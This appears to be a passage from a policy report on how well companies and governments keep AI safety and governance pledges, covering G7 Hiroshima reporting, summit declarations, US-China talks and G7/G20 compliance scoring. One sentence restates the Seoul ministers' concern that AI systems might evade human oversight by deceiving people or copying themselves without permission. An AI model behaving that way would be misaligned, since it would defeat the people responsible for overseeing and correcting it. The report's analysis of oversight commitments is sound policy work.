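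The fullest independent analysis is by Bogen and colleagues, most of them from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans.

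The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about particular models. A report's length did not reliably reflect the company's resources. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Anthropic's at ten. The shortest on their list, at nine pages, came from a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees.

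OpenAI and Anthropic gave different amounts of detail in their answers to the first question of 2025, which asked how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks several categories of risk under its safety framework. It scores both its models' capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards, and a model that scores "High" for capability needs sufficient safeguards. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in a single sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on the company's website.

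OpenAI's answer is more useful because it describes a company rule and roughly what triggers it. But describing a rule does not show that the company follows it. To judge that, readers would need to know which models had scored "High", what safeguards OpenAI had added and whether they were working before release. The question does not require any of this, so a company could answer it fully without giving evidence that it had kept a pledge.

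In more than 30 of its 39 answers, Anthropic only refers the reader to other pages. Those pages may be detailed, but Anthropic can rewrite them at any time. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the report itself, even if they have to copy and paste.

Yet one of Anthropic's few direct answers would be easy to track. The company says it publishes a system card, or an addendum to one, "with each model release". Anyone can check this by comparing its releases with its system cards, which describe each model's abilities, limits and test results.

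### What changed in 2026

The revised questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts. It combines tick-boxes with free text and shows which questions are for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use these systems. The OECD wanted to make reporting easier for small firms, and it added questions about AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some autonomy.

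Tick-box answers are easier to count than the free text of 2025, but they are still self-reported. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight described assessing the whole system around a model, including the tools and data it can reach.

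Two of the new questions relate directly to pledges. The first is how an organisation sets the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" unless it reduces them, and a note to the question mentions the Seoul pledge. Companies that signed in Seoul could restate their thresholds every year in a dated report that the OECD keeps. That would help outsiders notice when a company had quietly weakened its safety framework, provided the company wrote out the thresholds rather than linking to them. The second is who has final accountability for decisions about AI risk, which was unclear in most of the safety frameworks published after Seoul.

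The table compares the two versions with the four things a trackable pledge needs.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Each organisation, with no question on who inside it is finally accountable | Each organisation, which must say who is finally accountable |
| Deadline | Mid-April for the first reports, none for the actions in the code | A target date for inclusion in the OECD's analysis, none for the actions |
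| Indicator | None | Tick-boxes, with no minimum standard |
| Reviewer | None for the substance | None for the substance |

The changes help most with naming an owner. The missing indicator is harder to fix because the code encourages actions without defining how much is enough. As a result, no one can show that an organisation that ticks twelve boxes has followed the code better than one that ticks two.

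### Is open-ended self-reporting worth having?

The OECD can run this system without assessors, and any eligible organisation can join without first meeting a standard. This openness has brought in both firms with fewer than ten employees and some of the largest AI developers. A fixed form written for OpenAI would make little sense for a consultancy that only advises clients on AI, but even the open questions were a burden for some small firms, and several organisations marked some questions "not applicable". It is unclear how much time reporting takes. Organisations can choose to estimate their staff time and costs in the new questionnaire.

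Organisations may also learn from writing a report. Bogen and colleagues found that it can help them identify gaps, clarify responsibilities and bring scattered policies together. In its submission to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, the OECD says that the first round had already improved coordination between teams and that companies reported benefits with clients and investors. This is plausible and fits the theory that reporting changes the bureaucracy that does it. However, the testimonials come from organisations that chose to take part, and the OECD has an interest in its framework's success. Neither source shows that a company made a system safer because it filled in the questionnaire.

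The main objection is that the reports give readers too little information to reward good practices or punish bad ones. Researchers grade G7 governments on their own AI promises, but the OECD does not grade companies on the G7's code. If readers cannot tell strong practices from weak ones, reporting does little for a careful company's reputation, and a careless company can look much the same. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies may resist closer comparison because it could expose their gaps. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first organisations to file and met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Scoring might therefore make the reports more informative but reduce the number of organisations that take part.

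Some improvements would not need scores. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what the auditor found. They also suggest that governments take reports into account when they buy AI systems or award funding, which would give companies a reason to file.

Companies face almost no consequences for not filing. The OECD's list shows who has filed, so readers would notice that Meta has never answered the questionnaire only if they knew it had helped design it. The OECD could at least publish the names of organisations that pledged to file and have not, or whose last report is more than a year old. It already has lists of who pledged and who filed, as well as a 12-month rule, and it would not have to judge any answers.

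## Government pledges at AI summits, the UN dialogue and US-China talks

The G7 has a questionnaire for companies, but the AI summits have no equivalent for the governments that attend them. Anyone checking whether a government kept its pledges therefore has to start from the summit texts. The table lists the main government pledges from the four summits so far.

| Summit | Pledge | Owner | Deadline | Indicator | What happened |
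|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Commission a scientific report on AI risks | Yes, a chair | Yes, added in Seoul | Yes, publication | Interim version came out before Seoul, final one before Paris |
| Seoul, 2024 | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks | No | Yes, before Paris | Partly, "proposals" | The Paris statement had nothing concrete on risks |
| Seoul, 2024 | Launch a network of AI safety institutes | Yes, the institutes | No | Partly, that the network exists | Still active in November 2026 |
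| Seoul, 2024 | Promote AI education | No | No | No | Too general to judge |
| Paris, 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and ethical | No | No | No | Too general to judge |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Turn "aspirations into concrete actions" | No | No | No | Too general to judge |

Only the scientific report had an owner, a deadline and an indicator, and it came out on time. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers noted the interim version and looked forward to the final one "ahead of" the French summit. It appeared in January 2025, a few weeks before the summit. The wording may have helped, but the pledge was also easy to keep, because one group of scientists could write the report and no government had to change a policy.

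The report also had little visible effect on the next summit. *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of university seminar slides by Knott, says the Paris statement did not mention it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room.

### The Seoul ministers' promise on thresholds

Companies in Seoul promised to set risk thresholds for their own models, and ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union promised to work on shared ones. The ministers and the EU representative "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and campaign groups to identify the thresholds and define the abilities that could make a model a severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit.

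This is the only sentence in the statement that sets a date for the ministers' own work, but it is full of hedges. The ministers planned to collaborate and had an ambition to develop proposals for consideration. A government that held two meetings and produced nothing could truthfully say it had kept its word. No country or office was responsible for writing the first draft, and nobody had to publish it.

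The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, worded the same promise more firmly in its press release, saying countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". A tracker that copied its pledges from press releases would therefore assess governments against a firmer commitment than the one they signed.

The ministers' statement had already named two kinds of dangerous ability. An AI system might give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. To turn the first of these into a threshold, the proposals needed to settle questions such as how much help is too much, given a person's training and what they could already find online, and which test to use.

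The Paris summit was a poor place to deliver the proposals. Knott notes that the summit's statement contains nothing concrete about AI risks or safety. RUSI adds that the organisations involved had to present their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris instead of at the summit site. The ministers had tied their deadline to a meeting run by another government, which had other priorities. Officials may still have exchanged proposals in private. Because the ministers' statement did not require publication, outsiders cannot tell whether governments wrote proposals and shelved them or never wrote any.

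In November 2026, five of the same governments (Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands) signed the Paris Call, a declaration in which they promised to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". The declaration contains no shared risk limits and does not mention the ministers' earlier promise to propose some.

### The network of AI safety institutes

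The other Seoul promise was backed by AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain had set up the first, with £100 million of initial funding, and the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed, according to India Education Diary's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. An annex set out how they intended to cooperate on safety science. Ministers added the next day that the institutes would share good practice and test data, "as appropriate", and collaborate on guidelines for safety testing.

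Governments set up the network they had pledged. It first met in San Francisco that November and has since dropped the word "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call refers to it as an existing body.

The network's added effect is harder to see. At least four of the institutes existed before the Seoul summit, and their staff would probably have talked to one another anyway. The Paris Call says the network "can play" a role in making test methods and results more comparable across countries, which suggests that much of that work remains.

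The contrast between the network and the thresholds suggests that pledges with an owner are more likely to be kept. The institutes had staff, budgets and an interest in keeping the network going, whereas nobody's job depended on the thresholds. But the network was also much less demanding, since joining it commits a government to meetings and shared documents. A shared threshold could eventually require a government to stop its own companies from releasing a product, so a named owner might not have delivered the thresholds either.

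### A promise to track the promises

In February 2026, a week after the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI promised to "track progress toward past and future commitments" from all four summits. It wants to be able to say what governments agreed at each summit and "exactly where we stand on implementation".

The organisation's pledge meets about half of its own standard for a good one. It has a clear owner, but the announcement doesn't say when the first results are due or what they will look like, so the tracker cannot be judged late. The organisation named two meetings in 2026, the UN's AI for Good summit and its new dialogue on AI governance, as occasions to reflect on past achievements with others, but did not commit to publishing results at either. In the same announcement, it also promised to host regular calls on the next summit starting in spring 2026, which is easier to check.

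Any tracker of these summits also has to define a pledge. Including every sentence that begins "we recognise" will produce hundreds of entries and almost no verdicts on delivery, while including only dated promises will leave a handful of entries. The Partnership on AI's independence also matters, because technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, founded it in 2016. This is a more obvious problem for judging company pledges than government ones, but the summits have produced both.

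### Why the UN dialogue produces a summary

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the widest gathering of governments on AI, makes no pledges. The General Assembly created it by a consensus resolution in August 2025. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from a civil-society project, reports more than 3,000 attendees in Geneva, including over 60 ministers.

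The written result was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. This follows from the meeting's purpose, which the UN's official page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes as exchanging good practice, fostering "common approaches" and helping AI governance to reflect the priorities of all countries. The co-chairs could write a summary on their own authority, while a negotiated text would have needed 163 delegations to accept each sentence in only two days. A mandate to negotiate would probably also have been harder to adopt by consensus.

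An abstract of the summary in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN's office for digital technologies, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it
- gaps in computing power, data and skills limit which countries can benefit
- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life
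- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

None of the four is a promise, so a government could agree to all of them without having to do anything. The second, for instance, calls sustained investment "essential" but specifies no payer or amount.

On follow-up, CADE says the summary points towards the New York meeting. Organisations could also make written submissions. The OECD described its existing reporting system for AI developers, a form of follow-up that applies to companies but not to the governments taking part.

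The dialogue could still be useful to a tracker. It meets every year, almost every government attends, and a scientific panel reports to it. If someone else produced a list of summit pledges and their status, the dialogue would be a natural place to present it, because the ministers responsible would be there.

### What the United States and China have put in writing

The most important government promises on AI may be those between the United States and China, and they are among the hardest to track. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, a Chinese spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

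Both governments published more definite statements when Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the two texts. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. It said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026". Both also announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

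On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a third point, human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, relies on his remarks and quotes no written text.

| Point | Written down by both? | Owner | Deadline | Indicator |
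|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Yes | No office named | November 2026 for the next exchange | That an exchange takes place |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes | No office named | None | That the channel exists |
| Humans involved in military decisions | No text reported | None | None | None |

The US-China dialogue is the easiest pledge to track, but whether it has taken place depends on what counts as a dialogue. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. A reader who expected a working session between officials would want evidence of one. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which fits either interpretation.

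The incident channel has no date and lacks practical details. Bessent had proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, days before the leaders announced it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found two months later that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, or what would happen after one. The Seoul ministers left the same kind of gap, but it matters more here because an official facing a possible incident needs to know quickly whether to call.

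The military point rests on Bessent's account, and he describes its scope inconsistently within one interview. AsiaOne quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A rule covering any military decision would include a drone's choice between two routes, while one limited to major operations might leave out most individual strikes.

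Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. A tracker can record that an American minister described such an agreement, and when. But it cannot give the agreement a status without a published text, because there is no wording to compare with either government's conduct, and either could later narrow or deny the agreement without contradicting a document. The two governments may well have private notes of what the presidents said and may hold each other to them, but outsiders cannot hold either government to notes they haven't seen.

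Writing the pledge down would solve only part of the problem, because armed forces tend to keep secret whether a human approved a particular strike. A published military rule requiring such approval would be easier to check, but as with a company's safety framework, publication would show only that the rule existed.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, President Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. Governments and companies jointly signed the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

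Even the list of signers differs between government websites. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, names nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements, which accounts for the added governments but not for Sakana AI's absence.

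The texts also differ. The French and Dutch versions call for urgent, "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, but the Canadian version leaves out verification. That is a major omission in a document about whether AI developers can be trusted, and anyone tracking the pledge would have to decide which version Canada had signed.

For all the urgency, the declaration has no deadlines. Its individual promises vary a good deal in how easily someone could check them:

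- Governments will offer confidential channels through which whistleblowers can raise concerns about systemic risks. Each government either has such a channel or does not, so this needs only a date.
- The signers will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository. Anyone could see whether the repository exists, but nobody has the job of building it.
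- Developers will put in place mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. An outsider would need access to the company to test this.
- Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that changed nothing could claim to have kept this one.
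- The signers see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. They could satisfy this with a meeting.

A further promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This adds no obligation for a company in a country where the authorities have no such standards or where the standards are already law, although it sounds like the firmest of the promises.

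*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Mistral signed, although as of June it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, a pledge that the Paris Call praises as groundwork.

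### The case for vagueness

Diplomats usually write like this because they need agreement. Every additional detail gives some government a reason to object, so a text that 92 parties endorse, as in New Delhi, has less room for detail than one among nine governments.

Yet vagueness can also put countries off signing. Fifty-eight countries signed the 2025 Paris statement, according to the Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), but Britain and the United States did not. Britain objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against over-regulating AI. A more precise text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would hardly have persuaded the United States.

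A second reason for general wording is to get rival countries to sign. China's record gives this some support. It signed the general statements in Paris and New Delhi but not the more specific Seoul ministerial statement, although it attended the ministers' meetings (MLex, 2024). The American record fits less well, because the United States signed in Seoul under President Biden and refused in Paris under President Trump. The change of government explains this better than the wording does.

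*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) makes the best case for ambiguity between the two countries. Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the outcome of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington could present it at home as a set of deals, and Beijing could present it as a doctrine. Both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it.

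That may be harmless, even helpful, for setting the general tone of a relationship. It is a worse basis for an alert system, where two sides with different ideas of a "serious incident" could misread each other's silence. The September texts show that the two governments can agree on a month when they want to. Keeping the subject narrow probably helped. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators left controls on chip exports out of the talks.

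Confidentiality is a better argument against disclosure. An alert about an AI system may reveal a weakness that others could exploit, and the full results of a test of whether an AI system can help with biological weapons could be dangerous. But a government can keep the contents of a channel secret and still say which office runs it and when it was last tested.

The science is also uncertain. The Seoul ministers acknowledged that they needed more data on some risks, and any threshold they had set in May 2024 might look wrong now. This is a good reason to leave a threshold out of a declaration, but a weaker reason to leave out who will propose one and where they will publish it, since ministers can decide both without knowing what the threshold should be.

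Diplomats hope that weak wording will become firmer at later meetings. It sometimes does, and a precise text early on could have deterred governments that later agreed. On thresholds, though, governments set out an ambition with a target date in 2024, but their 2026 framework has no date.

### Britain's planned Manchester Compact

Britain will soon have to make these choices itself. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. There is no text yet. UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four aims, which it calls guardrails:

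- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good

The first and last are hopes about how the world should turn out, and no ministry could report that it had finished them. The middle two could become pledges with a little work. "Quick", for example, needs a number, like the one in Britain's planned cyber security law. That law, described in the same announcement, would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

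The announcement also contains one pledge that is almost fully specified. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The pledge has an owner, a deadline and an output to check, although "details" doesn't specify how much the institute must publish.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs US and Chinese support. Both countries may accept Britain's central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, since by Bessent's account their presidents agreed in Shenzhen to a version of it for military uses. They have less reason to welcome a deadline for reporting incidents or a right for outside experts to check their developers. If Britain insists on those terms, fewer may sign the compact, but dropping them would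 leave little in it to track.

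## G7 and G20 summit promises

Two groups of students, academics and professionals at the University of Toronto score how far governments carry out what their leaders promise at G7 and G20 summits. The G7 group has published scores every year since 1996, and the G20 group started in 2008. If Britain gets a compact on AI through the G20, the Toronto researchers may well grade governments on whether they keep it.

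Researchers can use the thousands of scores on file to test whether promises score higher when they include a date or name a body to act. So far, G20 promises with a date have scored lower than those without one. This weakens the case for putting a deadline on every AI pledge, although the way promises are scored may partly explain the difference.

### From communiqué to percentage

After a summit, analysts search the official documents for promises, using the rules in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A promise must be precise enough to measure, concern future action and bind the members themselves. "Will" and "pledge" normally make a sentence a promise, while "welcome" and "look forward to" do not, so the closing sentence of the New Delhi AI declaration would not have counted. The word "and" often splits a sentence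 into two promises, which helps explain why the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, produced 148.

The groups cannot score that many, so they choose a set of priority promises, 20 for Kananaskis. The size of the set depends on how many analysts they have. Members of the groups and their partners rank the promises, mainly by importance and by how well the set covers the summit's subjects and documents. They may also favour promises that governments can keep within a year and for which there is reliable information. The chosen promises are therefore not a random sample, and they are probably easier to check than the rest.

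For each one, the group writes down what would count as full, partial or no compliance. As with Wang and colleagues' 30 questions about the White House pledges, the indicator comes after the promise. Every member then gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. Analysts average the scores and convert the average to a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

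A government that only partly kept every promise would thus score 50%, so the percentages look better than a simple count of kept promises would. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, by Kirton and Rapson, gives the G20 an average score of 71%, but *AI for global governance*, by Rapson and Kirton, which covers a somewhat longer run of summits, reports that members fully met 54% of their promises.

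Other Global Governance Program rules can raise or lower scores. A member that had already done what the summit promised gets full marks as long as it does not reverse course. If analysts search everywhere and find no evidence, the member gets −1, although the program also instructs them, in its report template, to leave out members without data. For a multi-year promise, analysts work out how much a member should have done so far. If members promised in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025, for example, each would have to provide its share of $20 billion in the first year. Elsewhere in the manual, the program rejects equal yearly shares for financial promises because budgets often grow by a percentage each year.

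### Four strong actions

At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders promised to try to make sure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) scores eight members, the seven countries and the European Union. France received 0 and the others +1, for an average of +0.88, which converts to 94%.

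The promise had no deadline or indicator, so the G7 group had to invent a test. A member got +1 for taking at least four "strong actions" in the eleven months after the summit, and 0 for one to three strong actions or at least four weak ones. Strong actions included funding research on how AI will change work, teaching children about AI and working with companies to develop AI-based opportunities. Attending a meeting or making a supportive speech counted as weak. A member that promoted AI at work but did nothing for inclusion was supposed to get −1.

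Large governments routinely take the kinds of action counted here. Canada's entry includes C$79.1 million for a telecoms project by Ericsson, which the analysts connect to the promise because it would create jobs and student placements. It also includes funding for Ottawa-area technology firms, whose projects include drones that monitor avalanches. Germany's entry lists the EU's AI Act coming into force, although the EU had settled the law before the summit. The test had no baseline, so nobody had to show that a government was doing more than in the previous year. A member could also take four strong actions while opportunities at work became less equal.

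France's score of 0 shows how much the results depend on the analyst. Its finance ministry announced AI training for staff, and a public fund gave €400,000 towards an AI workshop that was expected to create about 30 jobs. France also hosted the Paris AI summit, which had side events on the future of work. The group's examples of strong actions include retraining programmes and leading summits on AI and work, so a more generous analyst could perhaps have counted four strong actions and raised the overall score to 100%. The analyst criticised France for not allocating significant money or reforming its laws, but the four-action rule required neither.

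### Scores for the G7's AI promises

The group has scored seven G7 promises that are mainly about AI. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) gives the first four scores below, and the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the two for 2025.

| Summit | Promise, shortened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs and for people at risk of being left out | 75% |
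| Biarritz, 2019 | Continue to explore ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an open, human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI process by the end of the year | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 88% |
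| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

The seven scores average 91%. According to Scott, a legal adviser to the group, the average is 78% for all G7 promises and 74% for digital promises in general. Kirton, who directs the group, concluded from the first four scores that G7 governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But those four were chosen from 32 AI promises that leaders had made by 2023, and some would have been very hard to break, such as a promise to "continue to explore" something.

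In 2025, Japan and the United States scored 0 for helping small firms adopt AI, and Japan and Britain scored 0 for using AI in energy. Both promises still scored above the summit's overall average of 80%. The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to produce a roadmap for critical minerals markets, including minimum criteria for a standards-based market. No member scored +1 on it. A promise only to "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East" scored 81% at the same summit.

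Some concrete promises have been kept, however. The 2023 promise gave the job to ministers with a year-end deadline, and it led to the Hiroshima code of conduct. At Kananaskis, leaders also told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. Kirton reports that energy and environment ministers produced it at their meeting in Toronto on 30 and 31 October. The G7 group did not include this promise among its 20, so the 2025 average leaves out an AI promise that governments kept on time. Both tasks were fairly easy, since ministers only had to start a discussion or agree on a document.

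### Dates, verbs and ministers' meetings

The Toronto researchers use the term "compliance catalyst" for wording that might help a promise succeed. *List of Compliance Catalysts* (Kirton and Kokotsis, 2018) defines 23, including timetables, numerical targets, money and references to ministers. Some catalysts, however, were associated with lower scores.

Kirton and Rapson tested several of these features, along with features of the summits themselves. They used 5,407 scores for individual members on 277 G20 promises made between 2008 and 2018. Their method was regression, which estimates how scores differ between promises with and without a feature while holding other measured features constant. They found that:

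- promises with a specific date scored 15.12% lower
- promises on a subject that had its own ministers' meeting scored 4.4% higher
- promises in more binding language scored 12.33% higher

These figures appear to be percentage points on the 0–100% scale. All three differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce them. But the 5,407 scores are not fully independent. About 20 members are scored on each promise, and whether it has a date is the same for all of them, so the comparison of dates rests on 277 promises. Kirton and Rapson report no adjustment for this and may therefore have overstated their confidence.

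The whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in compliance scores. Even taken together, a promise's wording, the summit's features and the size of each member's economy were poor predictors of which members kept it. Kirton and Rapson suggest that compliance may depend mostly on things outside the G20's control.

They consider ministers' meetings and binding language the most plausible causes of higher compliance, and they recommend both. Meetings may help governments share information and coordinate. But governments tend to hold meetings on subjects they already care about, so compliance might have been just as high without the meetings.

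The evidence on binding language has a similar problem. Kirton and Rapson counted verbs such as "promise" and "pledge" as more binding, and "support", "should" and "urge" as less so. The Global Governance Program lists 29 G20 climate promises coded similarly. The 13 with strong verbs averaged 81% compliance, and the 16 with weak verbs averaged 61%. But diplomats may accept a strong verb when their government already plans to act, in which case adding "will" to a half-hearted promise would not make governments more likely to keep it. The coding is also debatable. "We are committed to support" counted as strong and scored 13%, while a promise to "help overcome" market barriers counted as weak and scored 95%.

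A newer figure in the same manual greatly overstates the effect of strong verbs. In March 2026 Kirton added a measure of ambition that also relies on verbs. He reported that ambitious promises from Kananaskis had an average score of 78% at the halfway stage, against 35% for unambitious ones, and called this a possible paradox. But he had already halved the scores of the unambitious promises as a penalty. Without the penalty they averaged about 70%, which reduces the gap to about eight points.

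Rapson and Kirton later built a larger model, with 7,940 G20 scores and 5,994 G7 scores, that also controlled for each promise's subject. G20 promises with a date had a 40% lower chance of compliance, those with a timeframe of several years had a 37% lower chance, and those that mentioned money had a 55% lower chance. Promises with more binding language had a 37% higher chance. If these are changes in odds, as is usual in this kind of model, the 40% reduction for dates would take the chance of full compliance from the G20 average of 54% to about 41%. Rapson and Kirton report no effect of dates for the G7. The model explained 8.3% of the variation in G20 scores and 7.3% in G7 scores.

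Rapson and Kirton also used their data to predict which promises from the G20's 2023 summit in New Delhi were most likely to be broken. Only three of the 20 riskiest named a year, so promises without a date can also be risky. Most of the others were vague promises on trade or international cooperation, including one to "act in concrete ways through partnerships".

### Do promises with a named agent do better?

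Researchers have also tested the effect of naming a "specified agent", a body that governments say they will work through or with. One example is the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. A specified agent is only a rough proxy for an owner, since the Global Fund, for instance, does not have to answer for whether Italy pays its share.

Bracht and Nguyen (2018) converted 151 G20 promises into 59 observations in *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts*, and 477 G7 promises into 243 observations in *Multiple Regressions on G7/8 Compliance Catalysts*. The table gives their coefficients, which show how much the predicted score, on the scale from −1 to +1, changes when a feature increases by one unit. Where they ran several versions of a model, the table gives the first figure they report.

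| Feature | G20 | G7 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified agent | −0.198 | +0.589, and −0.765 for its square |
| Multi-year timetable | −0.270 | +0.129 |
| Agent and multi-year timetable together | +1.578 | Not reported |
| Timetable of a year or less | +0.041, not significant | Not reported |
| Numerical target | −0.055, not significant | −0.037, not significant |
| Reference to ministers | Not reported | +0.098, not significant |

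In the G20 data, an agent and a multi-year timetable are each associated with lower compliance. When a promise has both, an interaction term of +1.578 also applies, which more than offsets the two negative figures. One could therefore read the result as support for giving a promise both an owner and a deadline.

The model's estimates should not be taken too literally. The starting score is +0.538, or 77%. Adding an agent alone lowers it to 67%, and adding a timetable alone lowers it to 63%. Adding both gives 0.538 − 0.198 − 0.270 + 1.578 = 1.648, or 132%, which is impossible.

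The transformation may be partly responsible. Bracht and Nguyen include the squares of some features, which would be pointless if each feature were coded as absent (0) or present (1), because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. Some features must therefore be measured differently, perhaps as the share of promises in a group that have the feature. The estimate is also very uncertain, since with only 59 observations the data are compatible with values between about 0.3 and 2.9.

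In the G7 results, a multi-year timetable goes with slightly higher compliance, but the effect is weak and is not statistically significant in another version of the model. The model includes a squared term for agents, which makes their effect positive at low values and negative above about 0.77. At a value of 1, the effect is −0.176, close to the G20 figure, so the apparent disagreement between the G7 and G20 depends on the units.

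Two other problems make it unwise to rely on any single sign. Bracht and Nguyen test 23 catalysts and accept their weakest findings at the 10% level, so they should expect about two to look significant by chance. The definitions have also changed. Kirton and Kokotsis gave "by the next summit" as an example of a multi-year timetable, but the Global Governance Program now counts it as a deadline of a year or less.

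A reference to ministers, as in "we ask our energy ministers to", comes closer to naming an owner than a specified agent does. Its effect in the G7 data was small and could easily be zero. Numerical targets, the closest match to an indicator, also had small effects that could easily be zero in both datasets. These results give no good reason to add or omit owners and indicators in AI pledges.

### Why dated promises might score lower

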